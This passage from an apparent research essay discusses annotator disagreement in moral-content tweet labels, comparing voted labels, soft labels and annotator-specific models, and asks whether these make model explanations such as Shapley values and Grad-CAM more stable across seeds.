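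Disagreement can reflect a real difference of opinion on some tweets and an error on others. The labels on the tweet celebrating the arrest of six officers probably record a real division of opinion, which soft labels preserve. A mistyped code, however, is an error whatever one thinks of moral truth. In their 2026 study of rationales, Muscato and colleagues treat variation as meaningful but accept that some of it may come from mistakes or unreliable annotators. It is sensible to look for errors first, for example by asking annotators to reconsider their reasons as in VariErr, and then to keep the disagreement that remains. Filtering out all disputed tweets removes the real differences along with the errors.

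Even a soft label without errors describes only the people who were asked. A small group of mostly liberal students in Los Angeles annotated the Twitter corpus. If 30% of them see subversion in a tweet, that figure estimates how often people like them would see it. Researchers who treat the distribution as the ground truth still have to decide whose judgments it should represent.

### Do these methods make explanations more stable?

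No published experiment appears to have shown that soft labels or annotator-specific models make explanations of moral predictions more stable. There is reason to expect soft labels to help somewhat when the annotator panel changes, because one changed vote on a closely divided tweet moves a soft target by a third but reverses a majority label. This is no reason to expect less variation between random seeds, which was wide in the UCLouvain group's explanations of news articles even though the labels were undisputed.

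The closest direct evidence comes from photographs. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh trained networks with different seeds and compared their Grad-CAM explanations, which highlight the parts of an image that matter to the prediction. The explanations correlated at 0.901 across seeds when training drew one vote per photograph on each pass, and at 0.804 with soft labels. For the photographs that people disagreed on most, the correlations were 0.861 and 0.756. Both methods use all the votes and have the same target on average, so the way training presents the disagreement seems to matter, as well as whether the disagreement is kept. The paper doesn't report this correlation for voted labels, so explanations from soft labels could be more or less stable than those from voting. The training photographs also changed with the seed, so the correlations reflect differences in training data as well as the seed's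 other effects.

For text, Muscato and colleagues, in a 2026 hate-speech study, compared the words selected by a model trained on voted labels and rationales with those selected by a model trained on soft ones. The average overlap (IoU) was 0.42 in English and 0.51 in Portuguese. Switching to soft training may therefore change explanations considerably, but the study used only one seed, and two models trained on the same voted labels with different seeds might overlap just as little.

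With annotator-specific models, a researcher must also choose whose prediction to explain. In the bias-only variant, the annotator's adjustment does not depend on the words, so it cancels out of every difference in the Shapley formula. All 23 annotators therefore get identical attributions if the researcher explains the scores before the softmax step. The linear variant can give each annotator a different explanation of the same tweet. Shapley values are additive, so averaging those 23 explanations gives the explanation of the average prediction. That average might depend less on any one person than a model trained on votes from panels of three does. However, the linear variant did poorly on voted labels, which suggests that some of the 23 predictions would be unreliable.

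A fair test would repeat the nested experiment with voted labels, soft labels and randomly drawn votes, using the same panels and seeds for each. It would also need to compare explanations with a measure that doesn't depend on the overall size of the scores, such as correlation or ranking. For example, if soft labels lower the predicted probability of harm from 0.95 to 0.65, and the model's output with no words is 0.10, the sum of the Shapley values falls from 0.85 to 0.55. Euclidean distances between explanations would then tend to shrink by about a third, even if the order of the words changed as often as before.
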